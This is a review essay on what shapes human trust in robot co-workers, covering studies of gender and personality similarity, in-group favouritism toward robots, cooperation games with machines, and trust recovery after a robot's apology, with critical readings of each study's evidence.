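Partners can also gain more from knowing different things than from agreeing. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied a decision-making game in which the person and the robotic agent had different abilities and both made poor choices because neither knew everything about the environment. The agent estimated how willing each person was to accept its help and took that into account, which improved both the team's objective performance and people's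 trust in the agent. The comparison with the Michigan game is loose because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a robot can earn trust without copying its partner's choices, and that it can contribute more when its partner can't easily manage alone.

Trust based on shared values could also lead people to overlook other dangers. In the Zürich survey, people who trusted those in charge of a technology tended to see less risk in it. If the same happens with robots, a worker who trusts the handover robot because it shares her values may stop checking whether the gripper has closed properly, even though a weight of 2 on strain does not make the gripper less likely to slip.

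## How likeness in gender, personality and work style affects trust in a robot

Suppose the company gives the handover robot a woman's voice, the name Jessica and a chatty manner like the warehouse worker's own. This might also raise her trust in the robot, even though it doesn't change how the robot hands over a crate. The survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) lists a robot's gender and its similarity to the operator among the factors that affect trust, alongside reliability and errors.

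### Like attracts like, or opposites attract

According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, people like and seek out others who resemble them. One explanation is that similar people take less thought to judge. Someone who thinks well of herself can expect a person like her to have similar good qualities. She has less to base an opinion on when a stranger is different, so she has to think harder to form one, and it tends to be less favorable.

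The rival hypothesis, complementarity attraction, is that opposites attract because their personalities balance. For example, a talkative worker may get on better with a colleague who likes to listen. Lee and colleagues (2006) note in *Can Robots Manifest Personality?* that many studies of people support similarity attraction, while only a handful support complementarity, and most of those looked at romantic partners.

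Researchers also distinguish surface similarity from deep similarity. Surface similarity is likeness in features that people notice within seconds, such as voice, name and appearance. Deep similarity is likeness in personality, attitudes or work style, which people usually take longer to discover, and it can include values. For example, a colleague's preference for doing a job well over doing it fast is part of his work style, but it also shows that he values speed less than quality. Work style is therefore on the border between social similarity and value similarity.

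Engineers can change a robot's voice or personality in an afternoon, far more easily than a person can change her own to suit a colleague. This makes it tempting to win people's trust by making a robot resemble them.

### Warehouse workers and a robot named Jessica

In *Facilitating Employee Intention to Work with Robots*, Sangseok You and Lionel Robert (2017) proposed an experiment on whether surface and deep similarity make people more willing to work with a robot, and whether physical danger changes how much each kind matters.

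They then ran a study with 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to *Robots with personality seem more trustworthy* (2018), an announcement from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight conditions, which varied the robot's physical likeness and its likeness in traits such as work style and attitudes. They also asked participants how danger, as in military work or space missions, affected their willingness to accept robot co-workers. Robert said that people trusted robots more when the robots looked more human and seemed to have a personality. His statement doesn't make clear whether participants trusted robots that were like people in general or like themselves. The announcement doesn't include results on danger.

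In *Trusting and Working with Robots*, You and Robert (2024) followed this with two larger experiments on American warehouse workers. Participants read a scenario about a warehouse job and watched a video of their future co-worker moving loads and handing them over. The co-worker was either a person or a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. No participant worked with a robot, so the experiments measured what You and Robert call swift trust, which people form before they have any experience with a partner.

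The first experiment had 347 participants. The robot introduced itself as "RX-01 Jessica" in a female voice or "RX-01 David" in a male one. The PR2 looks gender-neutral, so participants could judge its gender only by its name and voice. The videos of human co-workers hid their faces. Participants answered five questions about work style, such as whether it is acceptable to be 20 minutes late for a meeting and whether a good team depends more on performance or on relationships. After each answer, the screen showed the co-worker's answer, which always matched their own for half the participants and was always the opposite for the others. The job involved either wooden boxes or toxic containers.

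Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The table shows how much that rating changed when the participant and co-worker differed.

| | Human co-worker | Robot co-worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different work style | −0.77 | −0.37 | +0.40 |
| Different gender | +0.21 | −0.18 | −0.39 |

A different work style reduced trust in a human co-worker about twice as much as it reduced trust in the robot. (This gap is −0.39 in the article's text and +0.40 in its table, but only the table's figure fits the article's conclusion.) A different gender reduced trust in the robot more than in the human. Both gaps were only just statistically significant.

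The table shows that even for the robot, a different work style lowered trust about twice as much as a different gender did. Gender's effect on trust differed between robots and people partly because participants trusted a person of the other gender slightly more, though that increase could be due to chance. You and Robert don't test the robot's 0.18-point loss separately, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that it could also be due to chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that gender works differently for robots and people, but weak evidence that a voice of the other gender lowers trust in a robot by much.

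Danger lowered trust by 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant, and You and Robert left danger out of their second experiment. The published analysis does not test whether danger changed the effect of similarity, so that question from their 2017 proposal remains open.

### The second experiment

The second experiment had 422 participants and replaced work style with personality. Participants responded to eight statements about being outgoing, such as "I see myself as a person who is talkative", and the co-worker either agreed or disagreed with them on seven of the eight. You and Robert also changed the trust questions to ask how comfortable and confident participants would feel working with the co-worker.

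The gender result appeared again. Participants trusted a robot less the more they felt its gender differed from their own, and this effect was stronger for a robot than for a human. But the model also includes the gender that the researchers assigned, which had the opposite effect on trust. When the two effects are combined, giving the robot the other gender seems to have lowered a typical participant's trust by less than 0.1 points, while giving the human the other gender seems to have raised it by about 0.25. This calculation is rough, but it matches the first experiment, where a good part of the gap came from the human co-worker.

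A different personality lowered trust, but the experiment found no sign that it mattered less for the robot than for the human. You and Robert suggest that being outgoing is less relevant to warehouse work than work style is. But they also changed the trust questions, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. The work-style gap in the first experiment may also have been due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.78.

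In both experiments, participants were more inclined to choose the robot over a human if they trusted the robot more, and less inclined if they trusted the human more. You and Robert therefore advise companies to be careful about bringing robots into teams whose members already trust each other. A worker who loses a colleague she relied on may resent the robot that replaced him, no matter what voice it has.

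### Whose opinion is it?

You and Robert explain the difference between gender and work style through attribution of minds, the crediting of something with emotions, intentions or beliefs. If a human colleague says that lateness is fine, the worker takes this as his opinion and expects him to be late. If the robot says it, she may assume that a programmer typed the sentence. She then gives the opinion less thought, and the disagreement reduces her trust in the robot by less.

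A voice can suggest a gender without suggesting a mind, so this explanation doesn't imply that gender matters less for a robot. The researchers You and Robert expect it to matter more, because the robot already differs from the worker by being a machine, and a different gender adds to the effort of judging it.

This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Only the second experiment measured how much of a mind participants thought their co-worker had, using statements such as whether it appeared to have intentions or a mind of its own. The robot scored 2.15 out of 5 and the human 4.37. You and Robert used these scores to check that participants saw the robot and the person differently, but did not test whether people who credited the robot with less of a mind cared less about its personality. The second experiment makes the explanation less convincing, because participants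 credited the robot with much less of a mind than the human, yet a difference in personality did not have a significantly weaker effect on their trust in the robot.

A simpler explanation may be that some of the work-style questions made little sense for a robot. One was whether the participant works better in the morning or at night. A worker can reasonably ignore a robot's answer, since its motors run equally well at any hour. But a robot with a speaker can be talkative or loud, so its answers about being outgoing might be informative. This would account for the results of both experiments, though nobody has tested it either.

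### What happens when personalities match

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies of personality matching with physical robots, with 980 participants in total. The average correlation between a match in personality and acceptance of the robot was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), which means that matching accounts for about 6% of the variation in acceptance.

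The results behind that average varied widely. By the usual estimate, about 71% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Matching may have helped considerably in some settings and had no effect, or even done harm, in others.

"Acceptance" is also much broader than trust. Esterwood and colleagues listed 24 outcomes from the wider set of studies they reviewed, including how much people enjoyed the interaction and how intelligent they thought the robot was. They classed only three outcomes as trust, and one of those was the total time participants spent taking part. We therefore can't infer from a correlation with acceptance how willing someone would be to put her hands under a crate.

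Esterwood and colleagues conclude that matching matters more to older adults. They found a correlation of 0.24 for people aged 45 to 64 and 0.13 for people aged 18 to 44, and only the first was statistically significant. But the figure for the older group comes from just two studies, and the confidence interval for the younger group runs from −0.22 to 0.52, so the true correlation could easily be as high for younger people as for older ones.

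### A robot dog and the case for opposites

Lee and colleagues found the opposite of a matching effect. They tested the personalities of about 200 students and picked 24 clear introverts and 24 clear extroverts. Each spent 25 minutes with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, giving it commands and stroking its head, chin and back. The extroverted version of the robot spoke faster, louder and at a higher pitch, made wider movements and flashed more colourful lights. The introverted version carried out the same commands in a more subdued way.

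| Rating from 1 to 10 | AIBO with a similar personality | AIBO with the opposite personality |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Social attraction | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Enjoyment | 5.7 | 6.8 |

The difference in enjoyment fell just short of statistical significance. The study supports the claim that opposites attract, but it does not show that people trust robots with opposite personalities, because participants did not rate their trust. AIBO was also a pet, and a quiet student who enjoys 25 minutes with a lively robot dog may not want a lively colleague for an eight-hour workday.

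Lee and colleagues think the robot's body explains the result. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that people prefer similar personalities when they read about someone and complementary ones when they interact. If they are right, You and Robert's design favoured similarity, because participants read the robot co-worker's answers on a screen and never met it. Working with the robot for a week on a real shift could reverse the result. However, the meta-analysis included only studies of physical robots and still found that matching helped on average, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

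People may also differ in whether they prefer a robot like themselves. Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, had 30 people watch the humanoid robot Pepper perform 45 gestures from a metre and a half away. After each gesture, the observers rated the robot's personality and their impression of it, including how likeable and safe it seemed. Fifteen gave better ratings when the robot's personality seemed closer to their own, and nine when it seemed further away. Two showed a mixture of the two patterns and four showed neither. An average over all 30 would have hidden these opposite preferences, and a robot that matched each observer's personality would have put off nearly a third of the group.

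However, this method can make a general preference look like a preference for similarity. If everyone prefers gestures that look competent, an observer who considers herself competent will seem to like robots that resemble her, while one who considers himself lazy will seem to like robots that are his opposite. Each observer's own personality score stayed the same throughout, so the correlations can't distinguish a general preference from a preference for similarity.

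The wider literature does little to settle how likeness affects trust in a robot. Robert, Alahmad and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions*, found 84 studies, all laboratory experiments, with a median of 36 participants. Only seven imitated a workplace such as an office, a factory or a shop. Kabacińska, Dosso and Vu (2025), in *Influence of user personality traits and attitudes on interactions with social robots*, reviewed 56 articles and found some evidence linking personality to a preference for similar robots. But the samples were small and the studies measured different things, which prevented clear conclusions.

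Matching a robot's personality to a person's probably improves that person's first impression of the robot in some settings. There is too little evidence to know whether workers in a warehouse would benefit, and no evidence that the same personality would suit all of them.

### Trust without shared values

In You and Robert's first experiment, software made the robot agree or disagree with each participant by copying or reversing the participant's answers. Agreement raised trust by 0.37 points, even though the robot in the video handled its loads the same way in both cases.

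A company could use the same trick. Robert gives the example of programming a robot to be a fan of the Philadelphia Eagles, an American football team. An Eagles supporter might warm to the robot, but she learns nothing from this about how it will hand her a crate. The likeness need not be accurate, because research on people, as Craenen and colleagues note, suggests that attraction depends on perceived rather than actual similarity.

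Suppose the worker can choose between two handover robots. One has a flat male voice and gives strain a weight of 2, the same as she does. The other has a voice and manner like hers but gives strain a weight of zero, so it always hurries. On the first morning, she may well trust the second robot more.

She might not discover her mistake for some time, since mismatched values reduced trust only a little in the low-danger simulations by Bhat and colleagues. The experiments on likeness don't show how long her first impression would last as she gained experience, because You and Robert measured trust before any work began.

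Likeness can also lead people to reveal too much. You and Robert warn that people may disclose private information to robot co-workers, which a company could collect without their consent. The worker might tell a chatty robot about her old shoulder injury. That would help the robot estimate her strain, but a manager deciding whose contract to renew would also be interested. They also point to research in which people became reluctant to send a robot into danger, even when its purpose was to spare humans that danger.

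A similar work style, though, can be evidence of a robot's values in a way that a similar voice or favourite football team can't. If the robot tells the worker that it puts care before speed, as she does, and its weight on strain really is 2, she has a good reason to trust it. The company could require engineers to base everything the robot says about its work style on its actual settings. The worker could then treat such statements as evidence, and complain if the robot hurried her anyway.

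### Whether to give a robot a gender

You and Robert suggest that a workplace where most employees are women might choose a robot with female characteristics. Their results weakly support this, because participants trusted the robot only slightly less when its gender differed from their own. Neither experiment included a robot with a neutral name and voice, so the results don't show whether a matching voice raises trust or a mismatched one lowers it, or whether a neutral voice would do just as well.

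Matching is also awkward when workers of different genders share a robot, because a voice that matches some of them won't match the others. The robot could change its voice for each person, but it would have to know or guess their gender, and a wrong guess could be insulting. You and Robert recorded every participant as male or female, so their results don't show how matching would affect workers who are neither.

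Designers could instead match the voice to the job. You and Robert cite earlier research in which robots gained trust when their gender fitted a stereotype. This can conflict with matching the person. A male nurse would get a robot with a male voice if designers matched it to him, but probably a female voice if they matched it to the stereotype of nursing. Following stereotypes also harms human colleagues. If a company gives women's names to all its robots that fetch and carry, it reinforces the idea that women should do that work.

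A neutral voice may not avoid the problem completely, because people assign genders even to rifles, wallets and mobile phones. Some workers would probably call the handover robot "he" or "she" whatever it sounded like. But starting with a neutral voice carries little risk for the company, and the robot can use it to tell workers when it is about to let go of a crate.

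## Group membership and people's willingness to cooperate with robots

A robot with a neutral voice can still belong to a group. For example, a company might paint a handover robot in the day shift's colours or mark it with the flag of the country where it was built. Social categorisation means sorting others into groups, especially "us" (the in-group) and "them" (the out-group). People tend to cooperate more with their own group, even when the groups are assigned arbitrarily, such as by coin toss. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

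### Which group a robot belongs to

The handover robot could belong to at least three groups at once, because it is on the day shift's team, comes from a particular country, and is a machine.

De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, review experiments in which people played simple games against humans and computers. In rock-paper-scissors, a brain region involved in working out what others think became active when the opponent was a person, but not when it was a computer. In another game, a region linked to negative emotions responded more strongly to unfair offers from a person than from a machine. De Melo and Terada conclude that people treat machines as an out-group by default. That may read too much into the brain studies, since people don't wonder what a vending machine is thinking either, and they don't regard it as a rival.

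People can favour a robot presented as coming from their own country. Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt tested this in *Social categorization of social robots* (2012). According to Jarrett's *Robot prejudice* (2012), 78 German students saw identical pictures of a robot but never met it. Half read that it was called Armin, a German name, and came from Germany. The others read that it was called Arman, a Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. The students rated Armin as warmer and better designed, credited it with more of a mind, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

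Jarrett points out that the researchers didn't measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people. The students may also have assumed that German engineers build better robots, which could explain the design ratings but hardly the warmth ratings. A matching group of Turkish students would have helped separate loyalty from opinions about engineering.

Arbitrary groups have no reputation that could affect how people rate a robot. In *Minimal group* (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues, 2011), 45 participants evaluated NAO, a small humanoid robot that the researchers had assigned to either the participant's group or the other one. When NAO was in their own group, participants rated it more positively and as more humanlike, and they were more willing to interact with robots in general.

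### Whom people spare

People can rate a robot highly without harming anyone, so Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith looked for a measure on which favouring one player would harm another. In 2017 they set two teams against each other, each with two people and two robots, and let players decide how loud a blast of noise each player would hear. The robots were less than a foot tall and shaped like upside-down cups with eyes. Participants gave quieter blasts to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team.

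In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) repeated the experiment with 81 students and two other kinds of robot. The students came in four at a time, introduced themselves by name, and received red or blue armbands at random. Each pair then met its two robot teammates in person. Some pairs had NAO robots that greeted them in English, while others had iRobot Creates, which look like robot vacuum cleaners and only beeped. The teams were in separate rooms and competed at guessing prices. After each round, the software supposedly picked one member of the winning team to give all eight players a noise level.

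The levels ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a chart put the threshold of pain at 120. Each level could go to only one player, so nobody could treat everyone equally. But there were twelve levels for eight players, so a participant could keep everyone at 115 or below. (No player actually heard anything above 100.)

Participants again gave quieter blasts of noise to robots on their own team than to people on the other team, even when the robots were beeping discs. They also gave quieter blasts to humans than to robots overall, but a player's team had a much larger effect than whether the player was human (0.59 versus 0.18 on a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1).

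Participants felt more like part of a group with their own robots, and less in competition with them, than they did with the opposing humans. Greater liking doesn't explain why they spared the robots, since they liked both about equally (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also thought the opposing humans had much more capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, at 5.5 compared with 3.7 for their own robots. (These figures come from the article's table, but its text states the reverse.)

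The experimenter had told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and that the noise was about as unpleasant for them. The students rated humans and robots as suffering about equally from the blasts, so it would be unfair to conclude that they knowingly hurt people to protect objects. The experiment shows which side people take in a game designed to make them take sides, when they have been told that the harm is equal, but not what they would do if they were sure that the robot felt nothing.

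Participants felt more like a group with their human teammate (5.4) than with the robots on their team (4.5). Similarly, Savela and colleagues found that people identified less with an imaginary work team if it included a robot.

### Uniforms, Lego and a race

*Trusting Robots in Teams* (You and Robert, 2019) reports an experiment that varied two kinds of attachment in 54 teams, each with two people and two small Lego robots. The people steered the robots by remote control to carry five water bottles past obstacles as fast as possible. One robot took each bottle halfway and the other took it the rest of the way, so neither person could finish alone. The fastest team won $100.

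To create a bond with the robot, You and Robert had some participants build their own from instructions. To create a bond with the team, they had some participants choose a team name, wear university basketball jerseys, and dress their robots in infant clothes with the university's name on the front. Some teams did both and some did neither. Afterwards everyone rated their trust in the robots and in their human teammate from 1 to 5.

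| | Trust in the robots | Trust in the human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Built their own robots | 2.76 | 3.81 |
| Did not build them | 2.42 | 3.79 |
| Had a team name and uniforms | 2.68 | 3.98 |
| Had neither | 2.49 | 3.61 |

Building a robot increased participants' trust in the robots but not in their teammate. The name and uniforms increased trust in the teammate, but did not reliably increase trust in the robots unless participants had also built them. Trust in the robots was highest in teams that had built them and also had the name and uniforms. A uniform therefore seems to be a weak way to make a robot part of the team, at least when people have no closer connection to it.

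Teams that trusted their robots more finished faster, while teams whose members trusted each other more were more satisfied. You and Robert conclude that trust in robots improves performance and trust in people improves satisfaction, though they warn against generalising from one study. However, participants rated their trust after the race, when they already knew their time, so a fast run may have made them trust the robots, rather than their trust making them faster. You and Robert also don't report whether teams that built their robots were faster, which would have been a better test because the researchers decided who built one.

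The contrast between trust in the robots and trust in the teammate is also weaker than it sounds. Only trust in the robots had a statistically significant link to finishing time, but the two coefficients were similar (−0.27 for the robots and −0.23 for the teammate). People steered these robots by remote control, so trusting one may have meant little more than being confident with the controls.

### Faces, smiles and cooperation

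In Fraune's game, participants had no choice about who was on their side. At work, people often have to decide whether to cooperate with someone who may not cooperate in return. Researchers study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

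De Melo and Terada had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. Their points earned them tickets in a $30 lottery. The researchers told participants they were playing either a person or an autonomous machine, represented by a virtual face typical of one of the two countries. In fact, everyone played the same program, which defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. No physical robot took part.

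When the face came from the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a machine. When it came from their own country, they cooperated about equally with both. De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture can cancel out the disadvantage of being a machine.

The evidence for this is only moderate, because the study analysed the two kinds of pairing separately. Finding a gap in one group but not the other doesn't show that culture changed the gap. Participants also tended to cooperate more with expressionless humans from the other country than with those from their own, perhaps because they were anxious not to appear racist. This tendency would widen the gap between humans and machines from the other country without any change in how people treated the machines.

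Facial expressions made a bigger difference. Some partners showed joy after both players had cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant. Others showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after both had cooperated. Participants cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the friendly expressions and 29% with the others. With the friendly expressions, cooperation did not differ significantly between human and machine partners, even when the face came from the other country.

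This fits an explanation that De Melo and Terada take from evolutionary psychology. On this view, people use race, nationality or a uniform to guess who is on their side, and pay less attention to these signs once they have better evidence. So a group label partly stands in for knowledge of a partner's intentions. The worker who knows that the handover robot gives strain a weight of 2 has less need to rely on its group label. A smile is questionable evidence of intentions, though, because the programs with friendly and unfriendly faces made exactly the same moves.

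### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported results from the United States that suggest something other than distrust may make people cooperate less with machines. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares those results, from 604 people, with new ones from 600 people in Japan. Participants played one online game for small sums of money against either a human or an AI program, which the researchers described as developed to reason like a human.

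One of the games separates trust from cooperation. The first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for himself with nothing for her. She can expect to gain by passing only if she thinks the chance that he will share is above 3/7, or about 43%, so her choice depends on trust. The second player doesn't need to trust her, because she has already taken the risk by the time he decides. He only chooses whether to give up 30 points so that she gets 70.

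The American participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they were more willing to take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation. More trust would not have prevented it, and in the prisoner's dilemma could increase it, because defecting against someone who is sure to cooperate gives the highest payoff. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* builds on a similar observation, that players are less inclined to honour trust placed in them by an algorithm.

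Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think a machine can be hurt by exploitation. The American participants reported feeling bad about exploiting humans but not machines. This is reasonable if no person loses anything, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people became more considerate once they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings. Karpus and colleagues' suggestion may also help explain why Fraune's students protected their robots, since she had told them the noise was unpleasant for robots too.

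In Japan, participants cooperated with the AI as much as with humans, and felt similarly about exploiting either. *Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) ran the noise experiment with Japanese students and found that they also treated robots more positively than Americans did, although they still favoured the humans and robots on their own team over those on the other. But De Melo and Terada found no significant difference between the two countries, possibly because their games were longer and had faces. For now, the evidence is too mixed to tell a company that its robots will be treated fairly in Japan but not in the United States.

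In the warehouse, exploitation would probably look ordinary. Suppose the cart robot and a worker from another team reach a narrow aisle at the same time. Because the robot always stops for people, he trusts it completely and walks straight through every time. The robot spends half the morning waiting, and the worker whose crates it is carrying gets them late.

Engineers could make the robot less accommodating, within the limits of safety. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* suggests that this might help. The machine penalty is the gap between how much people cooperate with humans and with machines. Agents run by language models closed it when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. A cart robot that took turns at the aisle might therefore get more cooperation than one that always gave way. Turn-taking would have to decide only who goes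 first, and the robot would still have to stop for anyone already in front of it.

### A mistake and an apology

Most of the evidence so far comes from on-screen studies or brief meetings with robots. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 examined trust between people and robots working together in a laboratory.

*I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, a 2025 conference paper, describes an experiment with 18 teams, each with three people and a social robot. Trust in the group seemed to increase trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which made them see it more as a member. This suggests that group membership can result from trust as well as cause it. Eighteen teams are too few to establish which comes first, but the idea is a useful corrective to the armband experiments, in which membership always came first.

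The other study is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, so it may not have been reviewed as a journal article would be. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), 40 people built figures from blocks over three rounds, following spoken instructions. Half got their instructions from a humanlike robot called Navel in the same room, and the others from a person who was secretly working with the researcher and followed the same script. In the second round, the partner gave faulty instructions and then admitted the mistake. Before the third, the partner apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions.

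Participants rated their trust after each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 (mistake) | Round 3 (after the apology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Robot: competence | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Human: benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Robot: benevolence | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Human: willingness to depend | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Robot: willingness to depend | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

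Participants rated the human and the robot nearly equal in competence throughout. At the start, however, they considered the robot much less caring than the human and were less willing to depend on it. One participant wrote that it "didnt seem like the robot really cared".

In Guo's study, overall trust fell more after a human's mistake than after a robot's. Guo had expected the opposite, because earlier research suggests that people expect machines to be perfect. But willingness to depend on the human and the robot ended up at almost the same level, so the human may have lost more trust only because people trusted the human more at the start.

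The most surprising result is that participants rated the robot as more benevolent after it had made a mistake. By then the robot had admitted that the error was its own, which may have seemed considerate. Participants may also just have been getting used to the robot. Comparison with a robot that made no mistakes would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

After the apology, people's willingness to depend on the robot was back to about where it had started, and was again clearly lower than their willingness to depend on the human. The thesis reports that overall trust in the human did not fully recover, but the shortfall was only about 0.2 points and could be due to chance. Guo suggests that people trust robots less at first because they see them as outsiders. The study didn't measure whether participants saw the robot that way, so it can't show whether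 group membership contributed to the remaining gap. It also relied on what people said about depending on a partner, and the partner's worst failure was a misbuilt toy. The participants were all aged 18 to 27 and came from the researcher's extended network.

### The cost to outsiders

Favouring a robot teammate can be unfair to people outside the team. For example, a day shift might name its cart robot, dress it in the shift's colours, and wave it into the lift ahead of a new agency worker who is waiting with a heavy trolley. They might do this even though none of them dislikes him or would say that a machine's time matters more than his.

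Fraune's results suggest that this lack of ill will is typical. Participants gave quieter blasts to teammates they felt closer to, but how they felt about opponents was unrelated to how loud the opponents' blasts were. When each level could go to only one player, though, giving teammates the quieter levels left the louder ones for everyone else. Similarly, when a lift holds only one trolley, letting a teammate use it first makes others wait.

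Using nationality to win acceptance for a robot is harder to defend. Jarrett reports that Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt suggested giving a robot different brand names in different countries so that customers would see it as one of their own. In a German warehouse with Turkish staff, a robot called Armin might please some workers by reminding the others they are the out-group. De Melo and Terada's faces would cause the same problem on a mixed shift.

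Treating everyone who works in the building as one team seems safer, with agency staff wearing the same colours as the rest. The company can also avoid making shifts compete for bonuses, because Fraune considers competition critical to how people behaved in her game. The lorry driver who comes twice a week will still be an outsider, so the rule about who takes the lift first shouldn't depend on whom the workers feel close to.
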